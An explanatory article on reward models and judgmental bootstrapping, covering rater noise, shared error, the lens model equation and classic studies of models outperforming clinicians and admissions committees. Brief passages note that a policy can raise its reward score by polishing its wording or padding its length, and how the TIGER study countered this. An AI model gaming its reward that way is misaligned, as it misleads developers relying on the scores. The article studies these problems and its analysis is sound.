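# Can reward models judge better than the raters they learn from? Judgmental bootstrapping and its limits

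## Reward models, raters and what it means to exceed them

A reward model scores the answers of an AI system, such as a chatbot, roughly as people would. Developers want to train chatbots to give answers that people prefer, but a chatbot produces too many answers during training for people to read. So developers collect a limited number of judgments, fit a reward model to them, and train the chatbot on the model's scores instead of people's. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A rater is whoever supplies the judgments, whether a paid worker, a specialist or, quite often now, another AI system.

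A reward model learns from its raters which answers are good, but it can sometimes judge better than they do. Whether it does depends on what kind of mistakes the raters make and on what "better" means.

### How a reward model is made

The usual training record has four parts: a prompt, two candidate answers, and a label that marks which answer the rater preferred. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, describe this as the canonical set-up. The reward model reads the prompt together with one answer and returns a single number, r. A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 then converts two such numbers into the probability that a rater will prefer answer A to answer B:

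P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding ten to both doesn't change it. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

Training usually starts from an existing language model, whose scores mean nothing yet. For each labeled pair, the training program uses the formula to compute the probability of the rater's choice, then adjusts the model's weights to raise that probability. Suppose that ten raters look at one pair and eight of them prefer A. The scores that best fit those ten labels differ by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4, because the formula converts that gap into a probability of exactly 80%. Disagreement among the raters narrows the gap, but A still scores higher every time, whereas a rater drawn at random from the ten picks B one time in five. Most of the case for reward models outdoing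 their raters starts from this difference.

Real datasets often have only one label per pair, so the model has to pool evidence across similar pairs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) mentions a later reward model variant that treats the task as yes-or-no classification and handles noisy labels better than Bradley-Terry.

The developers then use the scores to get higher-scoring answers from the policy, the AI model that writes the answers. They can have the policy write several answers and keep the one with the highest score, or train the policy by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the labeled pairs.

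Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, ran the whole procedure on a small scale. They gathered 2,000 AI-written research ideas, answering 400 requests, and had two PhD students and three language models each score all of them. They fitted a separate reward model to each rater's scores, using rankings and numerical ratings instead of Bradley-Terry pairs, then trained a small policy against the frozen model without consulting the rater again. Since a policy can raise its score just by polishing its wording, they also rewrote each idea in neutral wording before scoring it, and subtracted penalties for faults such as unsupported claims and excessive length. Each student then compared ideas from the policy trained on their scores with ideas from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. One student chose the policy's idea in 19 of 30 pairs and the other in 17 of 30, counts too small to rule out luck.

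Even a lopsided result of that kind would concern how well the policy writes, which is easy to confuse with how well the reward model judges. Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF that judging is far easier than producing. Someone who could never write a decent sonnet can still pick the better of two, and a policy trained on enough such picks may end up writing better sonnets than that person. This could happen even if the reward model judged no better than the rater.

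### Noise, differences and shared error

A rater's judgment of the same answer can change from one day to the next, a variation known as occasion noise. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found a rater who scored a chatbot's stock reply to "Hello" three times on a 100-point scale and gave it 10, 50 and 100.

Other disagreements are stable. When three people judge which of two replies is more "helpful", one may look for information, another for emotional support and a third for something to act on. Ghafouri and colleagues use this example to argue that a rater can be perfectly consistent and still answer a different question from the next rater. Such differences can be large. In the TIGER data, the reward model fitted to the ratings of Claude Haiku 4.5 put 91% of idea pairs in the same order as another language model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, but only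 46% in the same order as the second PhD student. A model fitted to that student's own ratings matched the student's order on 80% of pairs. No model can predict pure noise on new cases, so most of the gap between 46% and 80% must come from tastes that the student applies repeatedly.

Shared error is a mistake that most raters make in the same direction on the same kind of case. A preference for length is the standard example. Raters may take a long answer for a thorough one even when the extra text adds nothing, and *Judging the Judges* (2026) cites several studies in which reward models and AI judges favored longer answers. In its own experiments on health questions, an AI judge supplied the training rewards. One policy averaged 2,930 characters per answer. A second, trained with a method that changes fewer weights, averaged 1,058 characters and scored practically the same on the benchmark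 (0.295 against 0.296).

Fitting a reward model affects occasion noise, stable differences between raters and shared error differently. Liu and colleagues model the simplest form of occasion noise as a rater who sometimes stops paying attention and flips a coin. If attentive raters prefer A nine times in ten, and one judgment in five is a coin flip, A still gets 82% of the labels. The coin flips narrow the gap between the scores, but A still ranks first unless every judgment is a coin flip. When raters have stable differences, a model trained on their pooled labels learns a compromise, weighted toward whoever supplied the most labels, that may suit none of them. If nearly all raters make the same mistake, the model learns it as part of what makes an answer good, and hiring more raters of the same kind only makes the estimate of that mistaken preference more precise.

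Inconsistent raters can differ systematically from consistent ones. In a dataset of harm ratings for prompts, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points higher, out of 100, than the less consistent half. When they dropped the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict reversed on 18.6% of the prompts. Lenient people may happen to be more erratic, or careless rating may drift toward leniency. In either case, the errors do not cancel out to give the verdict that steadier raters would reach. Ratings can also vary because raters must choose one option when they think more than one is reasonable, which hardly counts as error. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) separates out this effect.

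Separating occasion noise, stable differences between raters, and shared error takes more data than most projects collect. Detecting occasion noise requires showing the same rater the same case twice, and Ghafouri and colleagues note that the widely used preference datasets seldom do this. Detecting stable differences requires several raters to judge the same cases repeatedly. Neither method reveals shared error, because the raters agree with themselves and with one another.

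### Better than whom?

When someone reports that a model "exceeds" human raters, they are often comparing it with a typical single rater. This is a low bar, because a model can clear it just by applying the raters' own rule more consistently. Suppose that two raters follow the same rule but each slips on 20% of yes-or-no cases, independently. They agree when both follow the rule or both slip, which is 0.64 + 0.04 = 68% of the time. A model that has learned the rule and never slips agrees with either rater 80% of the time, because only the rater's errors cause disagreement.

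Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, confirmed the effect in simulations. They trained a simple classifier on labels from two simulated noisy raters. The classifier agreed with the raters more than they agreed with each other, scoring 0.67 against 0.58 on the F1 scale, where 1 is perfect. Because the two raters followed the same rule, the result applies equally to one rater who labels everything twice. The advantage depended on the classifier having access to the information the raters used, and hiding enough of it would reverse the result. A similar effect may explain why, in the TIGER results, the reward model fitted to GPT-5.6 Terra's ratings ordered 84% of Gemini's pairs correctly but only 77% of Terra's own. Noise in Terra's ratings would explain the gap, although the two sets of pairs may also differ in difficulty.

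Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the single-rater comparison into a formal test. They leave out one rater at a time and check whether the model or that rater comes closer to the remaining raters on each case. On nine of ten datasets, at least one language model passed. A model can pass while doing slightly worse than the rater left out, because the test gives it an allowance for being cheaper than a person, which they set at 0.2 where the raters were experts.

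A harder comparison is with the consensus of many raters. Calderon and colleagues prove that if judges are scored by their agreement with the group, the optimal judge outputs the majority vote on every case (or the mean, for numerical ratings). A model might predict the majority of a hundred raters better than a panel of three does, which would be useful. But under this measure, a model loses points whenever it is right and the majority is wrong.

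The remaining option is to compare judgments with a criterion. This is something the judgment is supposed to track, such as whether an answer is correct, established without relying on the raters. Calderon and colleagues cite a study in which language models answered 85.0% of neurology board-style questions correctly, against a human average of 73.8%. They also warn that averages can mislead. If a model scores 70 on an exam and three people score 80, 80 and 20, the model beats their mean of 60 but scores lower than two of them.

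Only this last comparison can show better judgment, because only it counts the errors a model shares with its raters as errors. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), for example, reports results for Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 as judges on two benchmarks. On MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences between chatbot conversations, both matched about 85% of the labels. On JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct, Gemini matched 96% and DeepSeek 79%. This gap doesn't show up in their agreement with human preferences.

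Often, though, there is no criterion. Lambert describes preferences as what developers use when no right answer exists, and Liu and colleagues say that preference data typically have no "true label", since raters may legitimately want different things. "Exceeding the rater" can still be defined in such cases. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) define a rater's primary label as the one the rater would give most often if asked about the same item repeatedly. If a rater gives that label 80% of the time, a model that predicts it 90% of the time represents the rater better than the rater's own one-off answers do. Another option is to have the rater judge the item again with more time and access to sources, and to use this second judgment as the criterion.

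Both ideas assume a stable judgment underlying the ratings. The rater who gave the greeting 10, 50 and 100 may not have one. Another rater in the same data scored a chatbot's reply twice, giving it 87 and later 54. The reply was a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, and Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. A reward model would give that reply the same score every time, but its score would be no more correct than either of the rater's.

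### Judgmental bootstrapping

Psychologists and forecasters worked on a version of this problem long before chatbots. Judgmental bootstrapping means replacing a judge with a model fitted to that judge's own past judgments. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001) describes the procedure. An analyst collects an expert's predictions for a set of cases, records the cues (the observable features of each case that the expert used), and runs a regression of the predictions on the cues, without using the actual outcomes. The regression recovers the expert's judgment rule, which is the repeatable part of how the expert gets from cues to a verdict, and the model applies that rule identically every time. The psychologist Robyn Dawes coined the name from the image of people lifting themselves by their own bootstraps. The method is unrelated to the statistical resampling method called bootstrapping.

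In most of the published comparisons Armstrong found, the model predicted outcomes better than the expert it copied. He credits the gain to consistency, but warns that if the expert relies on the wrong cues, the model applies the wrong rule more consistently and may do worse than the expert. He notes that journal reviewers tend to be biased against surprising findings, so a paper reporting one has a better chance if its reviewers are unreliable.

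Reward models closely resemble bootstrapping models. Both are fit to judgments instead of outcomes, and both are most useful where outcome data are missing, which also makes their results hard to check. But a bootstrapping model typically copies one expert using a handful of cues, while a reward model usually pools many raters and takes the full text of an answer as input. A reward model also starts from a language model that has already learned a great deal from other sources. So if a reward model beats its raters on some criterion, the cause might equally be consistency, the averaging of many people's tastes, or knowledge that no rater supplied.

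The questions are how much of any such gain comes from removing the raters' inconsistency, and where the same process makes their shared mistakes permanent. The first has a partly mathematical answer, because an identity called the lens model equation separates what a judge knows from how consistently the judge applies it.

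## The lens model equation and the most that removing inconsistency can add

The equation grew out of research on perception. The psychologist Egon Brunswik held that people have to infer much of what they want to know from cues that are only partly reliable. He drew this as a lens, with the criterion (what the person wants to know) on the left, the judgment on the right, and the cues in a column between them. Lines fan out from the criterion to the cues and converge again on the judgment. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) traces the image to Brunswik's colleague Fritz Heider, who did not pursue measurement as Brunswik did.

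Kenneth Hammond applied the lens model to clinical judgment in 1955. Ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQs of 78 patients from four features of the patients' responses to the Rorschach inkblot test, and Hammond compared the estimates with scores on a standard IQ test. The median clinician's estimates had a correlation of .47 with the scores.

That figure could be low for several reasons. The inkblot features may carry little information about IQ, in which case nobody could have done much better. The clinicians may have relied on the wrong features. Or they may have weighed the features sensibly on average but inconsistently from patient to patient. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that people who see identical cues often give different judgments. The lens model equation measures each of these causes separately.

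### Two regressions and an identity

The derivation starts from two regressions, which Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, write side by side. One predicts the judge's judgments, Ys, from the cues. The other predicts the criterion, Ye, from the same cues. Each regression splits its target into a predicted part, which is a weighted sum of the cues, and a remainder:

Ys = Ŷs + es

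Ye = Ŷe + ee

The judge's achievement, ra, is the correlation between the judgments and the criterion, which equals their covariance when each is rescaled to a variance of 1. Consistency, Rs, is the correlation between the actual judgments and the ones the regression predicts, so the predicted part of the rescaled judgments has a variance of Rs² and the remainder has a variance of 1 − Rs². Environmental predictability, Re, is the correlation between the criterion and the prediction of it from the best weighting of the cues.

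Multiplying the two sums gives four covariances. Two of them are zero, because least-squares regression always leaves a remainder that is uncorrelated with the cues, and therefore with any weighted sum of them. That leaves the covariance of the two predicted parts and the covariance of the two remainders. Each is a correlation times two standard deviations, so

ra = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

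G is the correlation between the two predicted parts. It compares the judge's weights with the best weights, and researchers call it knowledge or matching. C, the correlation between the two remainders, represents unmodeled knowledge. If C is positive, the judge knows something about the criterion that the weighted sum misses, perhaps a cue the researcher left out or a pattern such as a symptom that matters only in older patients.

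The psychometrician Ledyard Tucker published this form in 1964, reworking an earlier equation by Hammond, Hursch and Todd. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) calls it a "mathematical identity". The equation holds for any set of judgments because its derivation uses only algebra.

G depends on the cases being judged as well as on the judge. Suppose that the criterion depends only on how thorough an answer is, while a rater goes only by length. If length and thoroughness correlate at .8 in a set of answers, G is .8, even though the rater ignores thoroughness. In a batch of padded answers where the correlation is only .2, the same rater using the same rule has a G of .2.

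### When a model of the judge beats the judge

Now replace the judge with the regression fitted to the judge's own judgments. Its output is Ŷs, which is uncorrelated with the criterion's remainder, so all of its validity comes through the cues. Its covariance with the criterion is G × Re × Rs. Dividing by its standard deviation, Rs, leaves

validity of the model = G × Re

The judge's inconsistency has dropped out. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, subtracted ra from this validity to get the bootstrapping gain:

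gain = G × Re × (1 − Rs) − C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

Everything before the minus sign is validity that the judge loses by not following the rule exactly. Everything after it is valid information that the judge had and the regression discards. If C is zero or negative, the model outdoes any judge whose rule has some validity and whose consistency is less than perfect. If C is positive, rearranging the terms shows that the model wins only when

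G × Re / (C × √(1 − Re²)) > √((1 + Rs) / (1 − Rs))

Karelaia and Hogarth's meta-analysis of human judgment studies supplies average values: G .81, Re .79, Rs .80 and C .05. The model's validity is then .81 × .79, or about .64. The judge gets .51 through the rule and another .02 from unmodeled knowledge, for a total of .53, so the gain is about .11. The left side of the inequality comes to about 21 and the right side to 3. C would have to rise from .05 to about .35 before the judge drew level. (The average achievement in the meta-analysis is .55, not .53, because the equation holds within each task but not for averages taken across tasks.)

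More consistent judges are harder to beat. With G and Re unchanged, the break-even value of C is about .60 for a judge with an Rs of .50, but only .17 for one with an Rs of .95. The gain is also smaller, at just .02 when Rs is .95 and C is .05.

Judgments can depart from the fitted rule because of occasion noise or because of repeatable patterns that a weighted sum cannot express, and Rs does not separate the two. Only the repeatable patterns can reflect knowledge, so noise limits C. At an Rs of .80, the fitted rule accounts for 64% of the variance in the judgments. Suppose the judge's retest reliability, the correlation between two rounds of judgments of the same cases, is .68. Then 68% of the variance is repeatable, so only 4 of the 36 percentage points that the rule leaves unexplained can be anything but noise. C therefore cannot exceed √(.04/.36), or .33, which is just below what the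 judge needs to match the rule's accuracy. With a retest reliability of .80, 16 of those points would be repeatable, and C could in principle reach .67.

Goldberg reports that regressions typically predicted a judge's responses at about the level of the judge's own reliability. Those regressions may still have missed part of the judge's rule. If two rounds of judgments correlate at .80, a model that had the whole rule would correlate with either round at √.80, or .89, because only the judgments would contain noise.

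Even so, a weighted sum can be more accurate than a judge who has learned a pattern that the sum cannot express. Goldberg describes a 1961 experiment in which Yntema and Torgerson trained people on a task whose correct rule was deliberately not a weighted sum. By the end of training, one subject had a validity of .84, while a linear model of that subject's responses reached .89.

In Goldberg's data, the inequality holds for the typical clinician but not for the clinicians' average. The study had 29 clinical psychologists judge from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The typical clinician had an Rs of .77 and a C of .08, which makes the left side of the inequality 4.4 and the right side 2.8. The model did better than the clinician, .31 against .28. Goldberg then averaged all 29 clinicians' ratings of each patient and fitted a model to the average. Rs rose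 to .89 because averaging removed most of the noise. C rose to .13 because the clinicians' unmodeled knowledge now made up more of what the model didn't capture. The left side is then 2.9 and the right side 4.1, and the model did slightly worse than the average, .33 against .35.

Camerer (1981), in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, concluded that bootstrapping improves judgments slightly under almost any realistic conditions, so people can apply it blindly when they have no criterion. The averaged clinicians are an exception, and they are also a closer analogy than a single clinician for reward models trained on labels averaged over several raters.

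### What the terms mean for a reward model

For a reward model, the judge is the rater and the case is an answer or a pair of answers. Nobody has to list and measure the cues beforehand. A neural network can also represent rules that no weighted sum could, such as that a confident tone is fine as long as the arithmetic is right.

The equation still holds if Ŷs is the rater's average judgment of a given text and Ŷe is the best possible prediction of the criterion from that text. The remainders are then uncorrelated with every function of the text, including non-linear ones, so the same two covariances are zero. Non-linear rules that a regression would have left in C now count toward the modeled part, and C reflects only what the rater learned from outside the text. A rater who runs the code in an answer, or opens the link behind a citation, may produce labels that contain information not available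 from the text. For raters who only read the text, C should be close to zero, and the gain simplifies to G × Re × (1 − Rs). This is positive for any inconsistent rater whose rule has some validity.

Re depends on the criterion. The text of a proof determines whether the proof is correct, so Re is 1 for a sufficiently able reader. But nobody can tell from the text alone whether a research idea will work in the laboratory, or whether advice suits a user whose circumstances don't appear in the prompt. A reward model given only the text can't have a validity above Re, however consistent it is. Random errors in an answer key also shrink the measured validities of rater and model, and the gap between them, in the same proportion.

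Errors that raters share lower G. If raters overvalue length, their average judgment departs from the best prediction, and a reward model that reproduces that average has the same reduced G. In a 1965 book that Goldberg quotes, the psychologists Cronbach and Gleser expected a computer model of several judges to correct for lapses of attention and individual quirks, but warned that it would preserve the judges' "common misconceptions".

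When the labels come from many people, the fitted rule is an average across raters. One rater's departures from it include stable differences in taste as well as occasion noise, so a low Rs doesn't show that the rater is erratic. Raters and reward models may also use different cues. *Components of Correlation and Extensions of the Lens Model Equation* (Stewart, 1976) extends the equation to compare judgmental systems that do.

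So far the reward model has been an ideal one that reproduces the raters' average judgment exactly, but a real one learns from a limited number of labels. Goldberg credits models of judges with "perfect reliability", and a reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time, but it may score two paraphrases differently for no good reason. Let f be the correlation between its scores and the raters' true average judgment. If its fitting errors are unrelated to the criterion, its validity is f × G × Re. A rater with a C of zero has a validity of Rs × G × Re, so the reward model is more valid than this rater only if f is greater than Rs. With the meta-analysis averages, the rater's rule has a validity of .51 when applied inconsistently. A reward model with an f of .90 would reach .58, while one with an f of .75 would reach only .48.

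### Ceilings on noise removal

A simpler calculation needs no cues and no regression, only correlations. Treat each judgment as the rater's average judgment of that answer plus noise. Assume that the noise is unrelated to the criterion and independent from one judgment to the next. The noise then adds variance to the judgments without adding any covariance with the criterion. Retest reliability is the share of the variance that isn't noise, so

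validity of the rater's rule = ra / √(retest reliability)

If a rater's judgments correlate .50 with the criterion and .64 with the rater's own repeats, the rule behind them has a validity of .50 divided by the square root of .64, or .625. Removing the rater's noise cannot raise validity above that. The lens model equation gives the same result if every departure from the fitted rule is noise. C is then zero and Rs is the square root of the retest reliability, so dividing ra by Rs gives G × Re, the validity of the fitted rule.

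Averaging over several raters can add more, because it also cancels stable differences between them. Suppose that each rater has a validity of r, and that the judgments of any two raters correlate at r̄ on average. The mean of n such ratings, each scaled to a variance of 1, still has a covariance of r with the criterion, but its variance falls to (1 + (n − 1) × r̄)/n. Dividing by the standard deviation gives

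validity of the average of n raters = r × √n / √(1 + (n − 1) × r̄)

As n grows, the validity of the average of n raters' judgments approaches r / √r̄, where r is the average validity of a single rater and r̄ is the average correlation between raters. If r is .45 and r̄ is .36, the ceiling is .45/.60, or .75. The average of two raters reaches .55, five reach .64, ten reach .69 and twenty-five reach .72.

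Most of the benefit therefore comes from the first few raters. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* describes a related result, in which J experts with a correlation of ρ are worth J / (1 + (J − 1) × ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of .36, five experts are worth about two, and an unlimited number are worth fewer than three.

Shared error keeps the pooling ceiling below 1. If the raters had only their partial tracking of the criterion in common, any two of them would correlate at r², which is about .20 here, but they correlate at .36. The extra .16 is agreement unrelated to the criterion, and it makes up 44% of the variance in the consensus of an unlimited number of raters.

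A typical clinician in Goldberg's study had a validity of .28, and the average of all 29 clinicians' judgments had a validity of .35. According to the pooling formula, these figures imply that any two clinicians' judgments correlated at about .6, and that adding more clinicians would have improved validity by almost nothing. Yet a simple formula that adds and subtracts five of the test scores reached .44. The clinicians had the information they needed to do better, but neither removing the noise from their judgments nor averaging them could extract it. A model of one clinician did reach .43, but Goldberg saw no dependable way to identify such a clinician without the true diagnoses, and the clinicians' consistency was unrelated to their accuracy.

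The assumptions behind the ceilings can fail in several ways. A rater who remembers the first judgment and repeats it will look more reliable than they are, which makes the calculated ceiling too low. Two raters who consult the same misleading web page share an error that averaging their judgments won't remove. Noise can also come with a bias, as it may have in the harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues analyzed, and removing the noise then leaves the average judgment biased.

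### The same arithmetic with pairs

For choices between two answers, percentages are easier to follow than correlations. Suppose that all raters share one rule for picking the better answer. On each pair, a rater follows the rule with probability q, and otherwise slips and picks the other answer. The rule itself picks the worse answer on a share t of the pairs. A rater is right after following the rule where it is correct, or after slipping where it is wrong:

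rater's accuracy = q × (1 − t) + (1 − q) × t

A reward model that has learned the rule and never slips has an accuracy of 1 − t. Subtracting gives

model's advantage = (1 − q) × (1 − 2t)

If q is .8 and t is .3, the model scores 70% and the rater 62%. These totals hide two opposite changes:

| Pairs | One rater | Majority of five raters | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule is right (70% of pairs) | 80% | 94% | 100% |
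| Rule is wrong (30% of pairs) | 20% | 6% | 0% |
| All pairs | 62% | 68% | 70% |

The model gains 20 points where the rule is right and loses 20 where it is wrong, so it gains overall because the rule is right more often. Where the rule is wrong, the raters' slips are the only correct labels in the data. Fitting a model discards these slips along with the harmful ones, and a majority vote discards most of them.

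The advantage disappears when t reaches .5 and then turns negative. On a set of pairs where the rule fails 60% of the time, the rater would score 44% and the model 40%. Any comparison of a reward model with its raters therefore depends heavily on which pairs are in the test set. If the set contains few pairs where the raters' rule fails, removing noise will look more useful than it is.

The ceiling formula gives the same result. If the better answer comes first in half the pairs, an accuracy of 62% corresponds to a correlation of .24. Two judgments of the same pair agree 68% of the time, which corresponds to a correlation of .36. Dividing .24 by √.36 gives .40, or an accuracy of 70%.

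The match depends on raters slipping equally often on every pair. Suppose the rule is always right, but raters slip on 10% of the easy pairs and 45% of the hard ones, with equal numbers of each. The formula then gives a ceiling of .79 for the correlation, or about 89% accuracy. But a model that picks whichever answer the raters choose more often would be right every time. So with pairwise labels, removing noise alone can raise accuracy above the calculated ceiling if some pairs are much harder than others.

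### Four routes to a gain

Removing occasion noise is one of four ways a reward model can come to judge better than its raters. The model applies one rater's rule without that rater's lapses, and the retest ceiling limits how much this can add. Only this method counts as judgmental bootstrapping in the strict sense, because Armstrong's definition excludes other people's opinions and information that the expert didn't use.

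Pooling raters removes the differences between them as well as the noise within each. Simple averaging does this without a model, and in Goldberg's data, averaging the clinicians' judgments helped more than modeling a typical clinician (.35 against .31). But as Goldberg notes, every clinician then has to judge every case. A reward model can learn from raters who have each seen different answers, then score answers that none of them has seen.

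A reward model may also use the cues more fully than its raters do. Suppose raters deduct points for factual errors but never read past the first screen of an answer. They would stop at the same place if they judged the answer again, so the errors they miss are not occasion noise. Pooling their ratings doesn't help if they all stop there. But a reward model might learn from the first screen that errors lower the score, and apply this to the whole answer. It would then catch errors that the raters would have penalized if they had read on.

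The remaining way for a reward model to judge better than its rater is to use knowledge from pretraining. A rater may believe a false claim about a drug, while the reward model's underlying language model has learned the correct facts from medical texts. If the rater's labels on easier questions train the reward model to score true answers higher, it may give a low score to the false claim that the rater accepts. The rater's G doesn't limit such a model, because the model no longer follows the rater's rule.

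The reward model can benefit from fuller use of cues and from knowledge gained in pretraining only if it copies the raters imperfectly. Given unlimited labels, a sufficiently flexible model would learn that raters don't penalize errors below the first screen and that they like the false claim. Its scores would then match the raters' average judgment, including their mistakes. More labels from the same raters reduce the effect of noise, but they can also make the model less accurate where it had judged better than the raters.

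If a reward model's validity exceeds a correctly calculated pooling ceiling, something besides removing noise and averaging raters must have contributed. If its validity is below the ceiling, noise removal could have produced all of the gain, but so could pretraining, if the model copied the raters' rule rather badly.

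## Studies of human judges replaced by models of themselves

Researchers were fitting equations to judges' ratings decades before anyone wrote down the lens model equation. In the 1910s, experts rated ears of corn each spring to predict the size of the crop. A researcher named Hughes had experts rate 500 ears, then fitted an equation to a typical expert's ratings. Armstrong recounts that the experts agreed substantially and that the equation matched their ratings closely. But the equation correlated only weakly with the actual yield, because the experts put too much weight on the length of the ear. Henry Wallace, later vice president of the United States, drew on Hughes's work in a 1923 article about "what is on the corn judge's mind". In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes credits Wallace with anticipating the psychologists by 32 years.

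Ear length was a poor guide to yield. Love and Wentz (1917), in *Correlations between ear characters and yield in corn*, compared the visible traits of seed ears with yield. The correlations for length, weight and number of rows of kernels were too small to help a judge, and only the ear's average circumference correlated significantly with yield. The corn judges therefore shared an error that their agreement with one another did not reveal. Hughes never reported how well the experts' own ratings predicted yield, so we cannot tell whether the equation did better or worse than they did.

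### Clinicians, admissions committees and students

Goldberg's 1970 study made that comparison for clinical psychologists, who used personality-test scores to tell psychotic from neurotic patients. The typical clinician's model was slightly more accurate than the clinician overall, and it was ahead in five of the seven groups of patients, which came from different hospitals and clinics. The task should have favored the clinicians if clinical lore was right that psychosis showed up in patterns among the scores, because a weighted sum would miss those patterns. In one group of 181 patients, the clinicians were clearly ahead (.20 against .13). Their weights were a poor match for the best weights in that group (G was .24), but their unmodeled knowledge was unusually valuable (C was .19).

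On the full set of patients, 26 of the 29 clinicians did worse than their own models. Goldberg then made the test harder by fitting each model to 123 patients and testing it on the other 738. According to Armstrong, the models still beat 79% of the clinicians. Models fitted to only 86 patients beat 72%, and using more than 123 patients brought no improvement.

Dawes (1971) studied the committee that chose PhD students for the University of Oregon's psychology department. A regression on a few items from each application, such as test scores and college grades, correlated .78 with the committee's ratings of 384 applicants. The committee admitted none of the applicants the regression ranked in the bottom 55%, so it could have used the regression to reject them without changing any of its decisions.

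Sources disagree on how much better the equation predicted success. Armstrong reports that its correlation with the students' later performance was about twice the committee's, but Kaufmann and Wittmann record a gain of only .06. Armstrong may have meant a different comparison. Dawes gives a correlation of .19 between the committee's ratings and the faculty's later ratings of the students, and one of .38 for a regression that was fitted to the faculty's ratings and so isn't a model of the committee.

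The committee's figure also comes from just 23 students, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about −.24 to .56. The committee had admitted all of these students. Excluding the applicants a judge rated lowest usually reduces the judge's correlation with the outcome, and tends to reduce it more than it reduces the model's.

Wiggins and Kohen got a much clearer result, also in 1971. They asked 98 psychology graduate students to predict the first-year grades of 110 other students from ten measures of background, aptitude and personality. Every judge did worse than a model of their own predictions. According to Armstrong, most of the models also beat the best judge and the judges' combined forecast. Kaufmann and Wittmann put the average gain at .17.

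### How much of the judge a model needs

A model can do well without the judge's rule, so these results don't necessarily mean that the judges had sound rules and applied them badly. When Dawes gave equal weight to the Oregon students' test scores, college grades and the selectivity of their colleges, the total had a correlation of .48 with the faculty's ratings. That was higher than the correlation for either the committee or the regression fitted to the faculty's ratings, which had to estimate its weights from half of the students.

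In 1974 Dawes and Bernard Corrigan drew the weights at random, requiring only that each cue count in the right direction. On average over many draws, the random weights matched or beat the human judges in all five settings. Equal weights did better than models of the judges in the four earlier studies they reanalyzed, including Goldberg's and the Oregon study.

A small calculation shows why the exact weights matter so little. Suppose two cues correlate at .5 and should get equal weight. A judge who gives the first cue three times the weight of the second will still produce scores that correlate at .96 with the ideal ones. If the judge keeps the 3-to-1 ratio but counts the second cue in the wrong direction, the correlation falls to .65.

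Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, repeated the experiment with 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies. Psychologists with doctorates had rated each candidate on seven qualities, such as leadership and communication, and then given an overall rating. Yu and Kuncel drew 10,000 random sets of positive weights and used each set to combine the seven ratings of every candidate. In a second simulation they drew new weights for each candidate, to imitate a judge with no consistency at all. They compared all the scores with supervisors' later ratings of job performance:

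| Method | Company A (231 candidates) | Company B, first sample (195) | Company B, second sample (421) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists' overall ratings | .17 | .16 | .13 |
| Random weights, same for all candidates | .18 | .34 | .24 |
| Random weights, new for each candidate | .09 | .16 | .12 |
| Equal weights | .19 | .33 | .22 |
| Best weights for predicting performance | .25 | .40 | .30 |

The figures for random weights are averages over the draws. At Company B, all 10,000 consistent sets beat the psychologists, who did about as well as weights that changed with each candidate. At Company A, 77% of the sets beat the psychologists there. The best weights look a little better here than they would on new candidates, because Yu and Kuncel fitted and tested them on the same people.

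Inconsistency within each psychologist was only part of what limited their accuracy. Each sample pooled the ratings of 23 to 30 psychologists. If one was stricter than another, or valued leadership more, that difference lowered the pooled correlation just as occasion noise would. Most of the psychologists had seen too few candidates for Yu and Kuncel to fit a model to each one, so nobody knows whether such models would have beaten random weights.

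Still, a model that beats its judge is weak evidence that the judge weighed the cues wisely. The model would also have to beat equal weights, and it often doesn't. But even equal weights were applied to information that people had already chosen and coded. The psychologists had produced the seven ratings, and people had decided which qualities to rate and assumed that more of each was better. Dawes argues that experts are much better at choosing and coding information than at combining it. Suppose one applicant has a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, while another has 680 and 3.7. Most judges would agree that both numbers matter, but few know how many test points should make up for a tenth of a point in grade average.

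In Hillel Einhorn's study of Hodgkin's disease, pathologists looked at biopsy slides from 193 patients, coded nine features of each slide, and rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings had practically no relation to how long the patients lived, although a regression on the features they had coded did predict survival. A model of the pathologists' ratings was no improvement on the ratings themselves, with Kaufmann and Wittmann recording a gain of −.01. Applying the pathologists' rule for combining the features more consistently didn't help because the rule itself had almost no validity.

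### Average gains across studies

The largest review is Karelaia and Hogarth's, which supplied the average values used earlier with the lens model equation. Their 2007 working paper covers 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers, with almost 320,000 judgments. (The article published in 2008 covers 249 tasks.) On average, judges had a correlation of .55 with the criterion, and models of the judges had one of .64. Reward models are usually measured by the share of pairs they put in the right order. If judgments and outcomes both follow a bell curve, a correlation of .55 corresponds to ordering about 69% of randomly chosen pairs correctly, and .64 corresponds to about 72%.

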